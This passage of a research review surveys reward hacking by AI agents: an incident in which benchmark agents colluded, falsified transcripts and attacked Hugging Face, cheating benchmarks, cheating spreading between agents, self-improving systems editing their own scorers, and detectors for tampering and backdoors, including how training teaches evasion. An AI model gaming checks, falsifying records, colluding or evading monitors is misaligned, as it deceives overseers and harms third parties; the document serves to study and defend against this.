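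Every need starts at 0.5, which makes the initial value of V about 0.64. This is also the most internal reward an agent can collect in an episode. Agents with the reset action collected 0.637 on average, and agents without it collected 0.592, so tampering added less than 0.05. It also removed the guidance that internal reward provides. Once an agent has reset its needs, picking up the key or opening the door satisfies no need and so earns no internal reward, and the agent has to find the goal with very little help.

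Metoyer's agents mostly did not maximise reward, so the result does not demonstrate Cohen's argument, although it appears to. An agent that maximised reward would have pressed the reset once and then opened the door, because the reward for finishing came on top of the internal one. Near the end of training, Metoyer's agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions, and their other choices were still close to random. They had found an easy reward by chance within the first few steps, and reinforcement then shaped their behaviour without any reasoning about where the reward came from.

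The search that chose the weights did not protect against the reset action because that action did not exist during the search. Metoyer recommends that the environments used to select a reward include any exploits that can be anticipated. That would have helped here, where the exploit was a single action that a random agent tries about once every seven steps. It would help less with an exploit that an agent discovers only after deployment.

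## How often current AI agents pass a check without doing the work

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a piece of software to break in through. The agent proves it got in by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Within days, hundreds of these agents were attacking Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

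ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the named weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. They included these tasks unintentionally, since it can be hard to establish what a weakness allows. Millidge attributed the impossible tasks to missing files. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

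The agents could have submitted the flag and passed. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. But the instructions warned that an agent would fail if it got the flag without a real break-in, and the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that a model would read each transcript, the log of an agent's actions, to check that the break-in was real. So they looked for ways to fake a break-in in the transcript and to remove signs that they had already seen the flag.

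At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined expressed a clear interest in altering those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts (at least 96 of roughly 1,300) contained falsified entries. The falsifications they found were all small tests of the method, and none faked a complete solution.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and apparently less to steal answers. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some agents also ruined their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which an agent pursuing only its own reward would not do. A habit of looking for ways past scorers, combined with a habit of helping other agents, explains this better.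 One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had sometimes rewarded agents for working together.

The 7% is not a rate for AI agents in general, or even for this benchmark. The investigators mostly studied agents that had used the message board, a few percent of those OpenAI launched. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question. The figure could also be too low, because the most skilful falsifications would be the hardest to notice.

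Another weakness is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, because they had six days on site and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. OpenAI could redact confidential material, though Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note.

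### When the proof of origin becomes the target

The agents misunderstood how the scorer worked, and their mistake in effect accidentally tested genuine-record reward. OpenAI used record-based reward, f(M), where the record M was the flag. The agents believed the reward was closer to f(M) × Ĝ, where Ĝ is the scorer's estimate, based on the transcript, of whether the flag was genuine.

This belief discouraged the simplest fraud even though the check did not exist, because agents that held a valid flag considered it useless without a convincing history behind it. But it also gave them their only reason to falsify the transcript. G is a fact about the past that no agent can alter, but Ĝ depends on a second record, which needs as much protection as the first.

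A false transcript may do more damage than a false flag, which misleads a scorer about one task. The transcript also misleads the people who audit the agent, investigate an incident or hear an appeal. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues read, the agents reasoned only about fooling the automated scorer, even though people would have read the same transcript.

These cases don't undermine the definition, since a designer can still decide that a flag obtained by the wrong route earns nothing. In practice, though, the history has to be recorded by something the agent can't tamper with. Some agents found logs that they could edit freely, and correctly concluded that these were not the version that counted. Altering the version that counted took a long collective effort.

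### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Impossible tasks change the incentives more than any other feature of the incident. In the coding example, faking a report on a solvable task is worthwhile only if the scorer accepts more than 40% of fakes, but on an impossible task 10% is enough. A trainer who sets protection for solvable tasks therefore leaves impossible ones exposed, and about a third of the tasks in ExploitGym were impossible. A right to appeal would at least have given the agents an honest option.

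Zhong and colleagues made the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* impossible on purpose, so researchers don't have to judge an agent's motives. But an agent may see that a task is broken and openly repair it, which a user might welcome. Cheating rates on such tasks are useful for comparing models, but they probably overstate how often an agent cheats when honest work can succeed.

### What CheatBench measures

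*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, tries to avoid this ambiguity. It covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, writing, protein design and software, and its tasks look solvable. Nine of the ten categories give the agent an opportunity to cheat, usually with a planted clue that leads to it. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails.

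The tenth category measures flattery by how far a model's forecasts shift towards the user's opinion. The overall score is the average of all ten category scores.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Protein design | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 100% | 5% |
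| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Mathematics accounts for about 6 of the 11 percentage points in Opus 5.5's average cheating rate. There, the agent is asked to prove an open conjecture independently, and it cheats if it opens an archive that claims to contain a proof. Opening the archive is closer to ordinary research than reading a rival's job application would be. In software, where the agent cheats if it looks for the existing repair, even Grok cheated on only 15% of tasks.

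Most of this cheating does not falsify the record. An agent that copies the coordinates from a file submits a correct answer, but gets it in a way it was not supposed to, like the agent in *BenchShield* that obtained the hidden telecom answers. CheatBench therefore measures how often agents ignore the expected process, which is a broader failing than forging a result.

Agents often know which process they are supposed to follow. In one run, Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than Opus 5.5, found a reference to a colleague's protein designs. It reasoned that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the file in its next action. Similarly, METR found in 2025 that models that cheated on its tasks disavowed cheating when asked about it. Models no longer reliably disavow it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security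 tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Telling an agent to do its own work usually helps. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, says such instructions can sometimes manage the problem effectively because current models follow explicit orders very closely. The instructions don't eliminate cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with one of the two reminders the researchers tried. Most users also won't think to forbid every shortcut.

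### Why Gray Swan's rates are lower

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) published its own benchmark, which defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in the objective or the scoring to get a good result without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan gives only a range, 0.7% to 9.5%, for a group of five models that includes GPT-6 Astra, which scored 47% on CheatBench. Three other models have exact figures on both benchmarks.

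| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

All three models score lower on Gray Swan's benchmark, at least partly because the two benchmarks define cheating differently. CheatBench counts an attempt to cheat even if it fails or the agent then does the work anyway, whereas Gray Swan's definition requires the agent to avoid the task. The benchmarks also present different opportunities to cheat. Both show the same wide gap between Opus 5.5 and the other two models, which suggests that the gap is real, but Grok and Gemini rank in a different order on each.

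There are only 25 scenarios. If they count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, about the same as a model that cheats about 4% of the time in each. A trainer could fix the first model's problem by removing one kind of task, but that wouldn't fix the second model's.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. A DeepSeek model had the highest rate of taking shortcuts, at 13.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one. These rates depend on both the model and the shortcuts a test offers, so no single figure describes how often agents cheat.

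CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, tests what models can do, so it counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, regardless of what the agent understood or whether it broke a stated rule. By this definition, an agent that looks up a published answer because nobody told it not to has cheated, because its score no longer measures its ability. CheatBench counts an agent as cheating if it tries and fails to open a planted answer, but the failed attempt doesn't affect NIST's measurement.

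CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its own past evaluations and had people check the successful cases. It found examples of agents obtaining the answers and of agents gaming the grader. In a Scale AI test cited by NIST, models did about 15% worse once they couldn't reach the site where many of the benchmarks' answers were stored. NIST also points out that loopholes make models that keep to the intended task look worse by comparison, because cheating raises other models' scores. The practices NIST suggests include reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt.

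### Cheating that spreads between agents

These benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time, while the Hugging Face agents learned from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* in which one visible test was wrong. Its instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled accepted or rejected.

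The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, no submissions to read yet | 33% |
| Teammates' honest work in the file | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the file, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the file, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Nobody had suggested cheating to the 33% who cheated in teams, but their instructions, unlike the lone agents', said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid added that sentence to the lone agents' instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 did in teams once it was removed. The agents seem to have treated a description of the scorer as permission to cheat, even though the instructions still prohibited it. This is a reason for designers to avoid describing record-based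 reward to an agent in those terms.

An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and apparent permission to use it. To separate the two, Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so the method matters, but much less than acceptance does. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible, which may be why most agents copied even a cheat labeled "rejected". The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat used it.

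Adding a line that said an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Where agents share files, a trainer who voids a falsified record would probably also have to remove it, though Vaid did not test that. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, and 82% copied one that had already been accepted.

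One planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, where each agent continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

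Four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, every task had a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% therefore measures how strongly an example can influence agents under favourable conditions. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Agents that rewrite their own tests

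Some research systems try to improve themselves by editing their own harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, runs it on tasks and stores the results. They test each new version on a set of tasks and keep those that score well. If the harness includes the scoring code or the log of results, an edit can raise the score without improving the agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with an edit that contains many harmless lines and two that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0.

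GPT-5.6 Luna audited the published runs of five systems. It flagged at least one edit in 18.3% of rounds for AFlow, the lowest rate, and in 84.6% for ADAS, the highest.

These percentages aren't comparable with CheatBench's, because Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks at least one of seven obligations, such as keeping records complete or attributing results to the right version. Careless programming therefore counts, even if the system didn't mean to cheat and the edit didn't raise its score.

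The auditor also makes mistakes. In a trial with planted edits, it found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of being wrongly flagged. The real rate is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering. Even so, the highest figures could include many false alarms.

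The flagged edits also persist, which is more worrying. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, HyperAgents and DGM, flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents. Those agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Selection by score does not favor removing an edit that inflates the score, and every later version builds on that edit. As with a forged report that a trainer discovers hundreds of steps too late, such an edit is easiest to fix if it is caught before the system keeps it.

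### Changed behaviour or familiar tests?

The low rates of the newest models could mean that developers have made them more honest, or that the models have learned to recognise this kind of test. The evidence for greater honesty is strongest for Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in three tests run by separate groups. Phan and colleagues tested it in September, so Anthropic could not have trained it on the benchmark that Gray Swan published in December. This is not conclusive, because Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, and those may resemble the public one. Vaid's problems came from a benchmark that had been public since 2025. But a model that had only memorised the right response to faulty tests probably would not do well on CheatBench, where the tasks look sound.

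Its honesty still has gaps, as the 62% in mathematics shows. Anthropic's models are also not necessarily safer in teams generally. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The case for GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker. Its 0.8% comes from one benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, scored 47% on CheatBench but at most 9.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so most of the difference between 47% and 0.8% seems to come from the benchmarks rather than from improvement in the later model. Gray Swan's scenarios may be closer to what OpenAI trains against. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests. But the news site Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which makes good results in such tests harder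 to interpret.

In one experiment, OpenAI used invented documents to change what a model believed its grader preferred. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on that belief, and reinforcement learning mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences. Such a model would behave well on any benchmark whose purpose it recognised, and its behaviour elsewhere would depend on what it thought the grader wanted.

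In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less than the others. This seems to be evidence against the idea that models behave well only when they notice a test. However, finding a planted clue gives an agent both a reason to be suspicious and an opportunity to cheat, so suspicion and cheating would tend to occur together even if suspicion did make agents more careful.

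Small changes to an agent's setup can also greatly change how often it cheats. Across the nine CheatBench categories that use a harness, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own harness and 96.6% with a general one. In a chess task, changing one sentence about the purpose of the game sharply reduced cheating. A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models partly because they found fewer of the clues. A convincing test of honesty would therefore vary the harness, the wording and the type of shortcut, and would confirm that an agent that didn't cheat had noticed that it could.

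Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent that meets 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. In training, 10,000 episodes with one opportunity each would contain about 80 cheats at the lower rate. If they pass the scorer's check, training reinforces them, and the cheating rate may rise.

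## Can a false record be told from a true one?

The first and third views both assume that somebody can recognise a false record. An audit deters falsification only if it exposes the false reports it examines, and a trainer who voids falsified reports has to know which ones they are. Where rerunning the tests can't show whether a record is false, the trainer needs a detector, a program that estimates this from other evidence.

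### A benchmark of falsified measurements

Work on such detectors began with a benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023. Each example has a text describing some events and several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. The trusted examples are all easy, and their measurements are all correct. The untrusted examples are harder, and in some of them every measurement is "yes" although the outcome never happened. A detector can learn from all the texts and measurements, but not from whether the outcome really happened in the untrusted examples. A trainer who understood an agent's early, simple work but can no longer follow what it does is in a similar position.

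| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | A diamond is still in a vault after a short program has run | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | Programs built from simple actions |
| Stories | An AI system really earned a set profit | Bank website, call to the bank, list of transactions | Stories in simple language |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | A limited set of conditions |
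| Function correctness | A function is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines |

Every method starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements from the text. To predict that a tampered sensor will report success, the model probably has to represent the tampering, as in the vault example. Most of the methods then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate real successes from faked ones. Since the researchers can't show the probe any labelled fakes, each method needs a substitute:

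- Probing for evidence of tampering uses botched attempts. If some measurements report success and others don't, somebody has probably interfered. The probe learns to tell these cases from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to cases where every measurement looks good.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted successes from all untrusted ones, in the hope that the faked ones look strangest.
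- Probing after concept erasure first removes the part of the activity that indicates whether all the measurements report success, then trains on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model, but leaves untrusted successes out of the training for its overall verdict, so that the verdict has less reason to depend on signs of tampering.

There are two baselines. One trains only on the trusted examples, and the other learns to predict whether all the measurements will report success.

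The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A probe trained on the true answers gives a rough ceiling. On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods beat both baselines, though Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap to the ceiling as small in one place and large in another.

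The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and no method came close to it. Probes trained on the trusted stories could do worse than guessing, because some feature that correlated with success in the easy stories correlated with tampering in the hard ones. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on the stories, and it also beat the baselines on the text properties dataset. No method beat the baselines on function correctness, the dataset most like the test report in the coding example.

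A likely reason is that the best method depends on failed tampering leaving traces. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty vault, that suggests tampering, but a function that passes some tests and fails others usually just has a bug. The method also can't distinguish an agent that tampers with the sensors from one that defends them against somebody else, because both leave signs of interference.

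Suppose a detector scores 0.93, and the values it assigns to genuine and false reports follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 95% of the false reports then also flags about 33% of the genuine ones. If the trainer voids every flagged report in the coding example, honest work is worth about 0.10 instead of 0.30, and a false report about −0.05. Honest work is still the better choice. But if the trainer also imposes a fine of 1, honest work is worth about −0.09, and the agent is better off giving up. With a detector that scores 0.99, a threshold that catches 95% of false reports flags only 5% of genuine ones, and honest work is worth about 0.24 even with the fine. Fining therefore requires a much better detector than voiding does.

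The benchmark attracted little follow-up at first. One reviewer, commenting on the team's own summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, counted only two citations and doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Much of the later progress has come on other tests that address a similar question about a model's internal activity.

### Measurements that look good for an unusual reason

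ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a more general approach. The trainer explains why a model predicts good-looking measurements in the trusted cases. In the vault, for example, the cameras keep showing the diamond because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. When the measurements look good in a new case, the trainer checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the explanation no longer holds, even though the picture is unchanged.

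This approach looks for unusual processing inside the model, not for unusual inputs as an ordinary outlier detector does. It therefore estimates something close to G, whether the record arose in the normal way. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a simple one. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow an error-prone rule when it mentions Bob. Their detector learns only from Alice's easy questions. It turns the model's internal activity on each question into a list of numbers, x, and measures how far x lies from the trusted average, μ:

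d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ describes how the numbers vary together in the trusted examples, so a deviation counts more in directions where those examples hardly vary. The detector has to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, although it has seen neither kind.

The detectors' early success may have come partly from recognising the names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 32 and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. Detection became harder on most of the tasks they checked. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, the average was always below 0.8 and often close to guessing. No detector worked for every model and task.

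Combining these detectors might not help much, because several detectors that read the same activity may catch little more than one would. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, and the scores of two of them had a correlation of 0.97.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how each change affects its error on every example, instead of reading the model's activity directly. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new case if its error doesn't rise and fall with the errors on trusted cases.

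They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody trains into a model to appear only when a certain cue is present. These are their results for language models.

| Backdoor | Best detector that reads activity | Parameter changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase triggers it | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The model must infer the user's job | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training hid it from detectors that read activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

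These scores are far better than those on the diamond programs, but the tasks are different. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use parameters that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary performance and somebody would notice. An agent that falsifies a test report may use the same programming skills as one that writes an honest program, which would make the two cases harder to tell apart. The last row also offers limited reassurance, because the training hid the backdoor from other detectors, not this one.

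The method takes much more computation than reading activity, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that takes less. It also needs examples in which the trainer trusts both the answer and how the model reached it. Accuracy fell only gradually as contamination of those examples rose to 5%.

### When the reasons can't be separated

A detector that looks for unusual reasons will raise false alarms when an agent does honest work in a new way. If the trusted examples contain only short, conventional programs, an ingenious correct solution may look as strange as a forgery. The detector makes the opposite mistake when the trusted examples contain undiscovered tampering, because it then treats that tampering as normal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers still lack good ways to isolate a single mechanism in a network,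 so it is often unclear what a detector should compare.

Even with perfect trusted examples, a deeper problem would remain, which is that the same result can arise for different reasons. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. A prime always passes, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. But a few, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for every a. 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a different reason, and passing the test doesn't show which reason applies.

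Mathematicians now have tests that distinguish primes from the composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, but a person or a network could learn the Fermat test without discovering these other tests. Likewise, a model might predict good sensor readings through two different mechanisms, with no efficient way to find out which one it had used. In that case, training could not produce an honest reporter, and better tools for reading the model wouldn't help either.

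ARC knew of no clear example where two mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but it gave only about a 20% chance that some general principle guarantees they can be told apart and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One of its fallbacks is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier than fooling them, which returns to the first view. ARC has since revised its plans and now hopes to track structure as training adds it to a model and use this to estimate how the model will behave.

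### Asking the agent

An agent that has cheated often knows it and can report it afterwards, as *Misalignment classifiers* notes, so the trainer could simply ask.

In late 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and what shortcuts it had taken. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept this reward separate from the answer's, so admitting a hack did not reduce the model's reward. In tests for reward hacking and other faults, the model often admitted misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

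A confession is still a record, and the model can falsify it. A model that has hacked a task gains by confessing if the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial. Checking a confession is easier for the judge than finding the hack unaided, because the confession describes what to look for. If the judge can't check either statement, training rewards whichever sounds more plausible, which may well be the denial. A model also can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed, such as a bug that the tests missed.

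Keeping the two rewards separate also limits how the trainer can use a confession. Suppose the trainer voids the task reward whenever the model confesses. If the task reward is 1, an honest confession or an accepted denial earns w, and the judge accepts half of all false denials, then a model that cheated earns w by confessing and an average of 1 + 0.5w by denying. It gains by confessing only if w is greater than 2. With a smaller w, the trainer can still use confessions to find weak tests and estimate how often the model cheats, but voiding the task reward in response to them would teach the model to deny.

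### What penalties leave behind

Any detector becomes less informative once training penalises what it detects. Suppose an agent produces 100 false reports and the detector catches 95. If training eliminates those 95, the same detector catches none of the five that remain. The trainer sees the number of detected false reports fall to zero, which would also happen if the agent had become honest. Meanwhile, the five undetected reports still earn their reward, so training may make reports like them more common.

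Several experiments show parts of this process. Agents that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it. Training can also change a model's internal activity directly. Training penalized the backdoored model in the last row of the table above for any visible difference between its normal and triggered activity, and one standard detector scored only 0.66 on it. Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable signal, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

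Even without a detector, a model whose first hack fails can later find one that works. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on programming problems and let them edit the test code. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new versions too. They went back to trying to solve the problems, earned little reward, and after about 25 training steps returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that their programs always passed. On easier problems, where honest work earned more reward, one of the two models never went back to hacking.

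The same study provides some of the best evidence that penalties can work. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair described exploiting a measure, and the other described pursuing the measure's purpose. They derived a "shortcut" signal from the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. During training, they reduced the reward for answers whose signal was above the group's average. They compared this with a penalty based on another language model's verdict.

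| Training | Hacking by Phi-4-mini | Hacking by Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Penalty from the shortcut signal | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Wu and Tang counted hacks by checking whether the model rewrote the tests, not by the detector's signal, so the models had not merely learned to hide their hacking from the detector. Phi-4-mini also solved 12.0% of problems instead of 1.2% when it couldn't edit the tests. A model that never had the opportunity to hack solved 15.2%.

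The remaining hacks are the ones that matter for the selection problem. An answer with a below-average signal keeps its full reward, so a model could still gain by hacking in a way that produces a weak signal. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining hacks did this. Wu and Tang found that training hardly changed the signal's direction inside the models, but they checked only models trained without the penalty, where changing it would have earned no extra reward.

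Li and colleagues nearly eliminated hacking by penalizing it, using a detector that caught every hack it examined. Penalties seem to work best when the detector misses little and honest work earns enough reward to be a real alternative. When the detector has gaps and the tasks are almost impossible, training puts much more pressure on the system to find the gaps.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

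A trainer can avoid selecting for undetected forgeries by never using the detector to set rewards. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase without warning, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you advertise the phrase on a poster with a large cash prize, anybody can look up the answer first.

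In the post's opening scenario, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned system. Suppose that 90% of honest agents pass a detector and 10% of dishonest ones do. An agent that passes then has a 50% chance of being honest. If the trainer discards each agent that fails and tries another method, the first agent to pass still has a 50% chance of being honest, because each attempt is independent. If training instead rewards passing and every agent learns to pass, then passing is no evidence of honesty, and the chance stays at 10% unless the training has also made some agents honest.

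Keeping a detector out of training is of little use when honest agents are rare and the detector is weak. If only 1% of agents are honest and they are just twice as likely to pass, an agent that passes has only about a 2% chance of being honest. The trainer also has to discard or retrain every agent that fails, which is expensive. And if trainers keep adjusting their methods until an agent passes, they are training against the detector, only more slowly. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that developing methods this way, or even training against detectors, has some value, which increases with the detector's robustness.

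*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about Bob, argues that a trainer has many imperfect signals and should use some in training while keeping others in reserve. For test reports, a fast detector could screen every episode during training, while a slower one checked a random sample without affecting any reward. If the first stopped finding forgeries while the second kept finding them, the trainer would know that the agent had learned to evade the first. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, so they should not both read the same activity.
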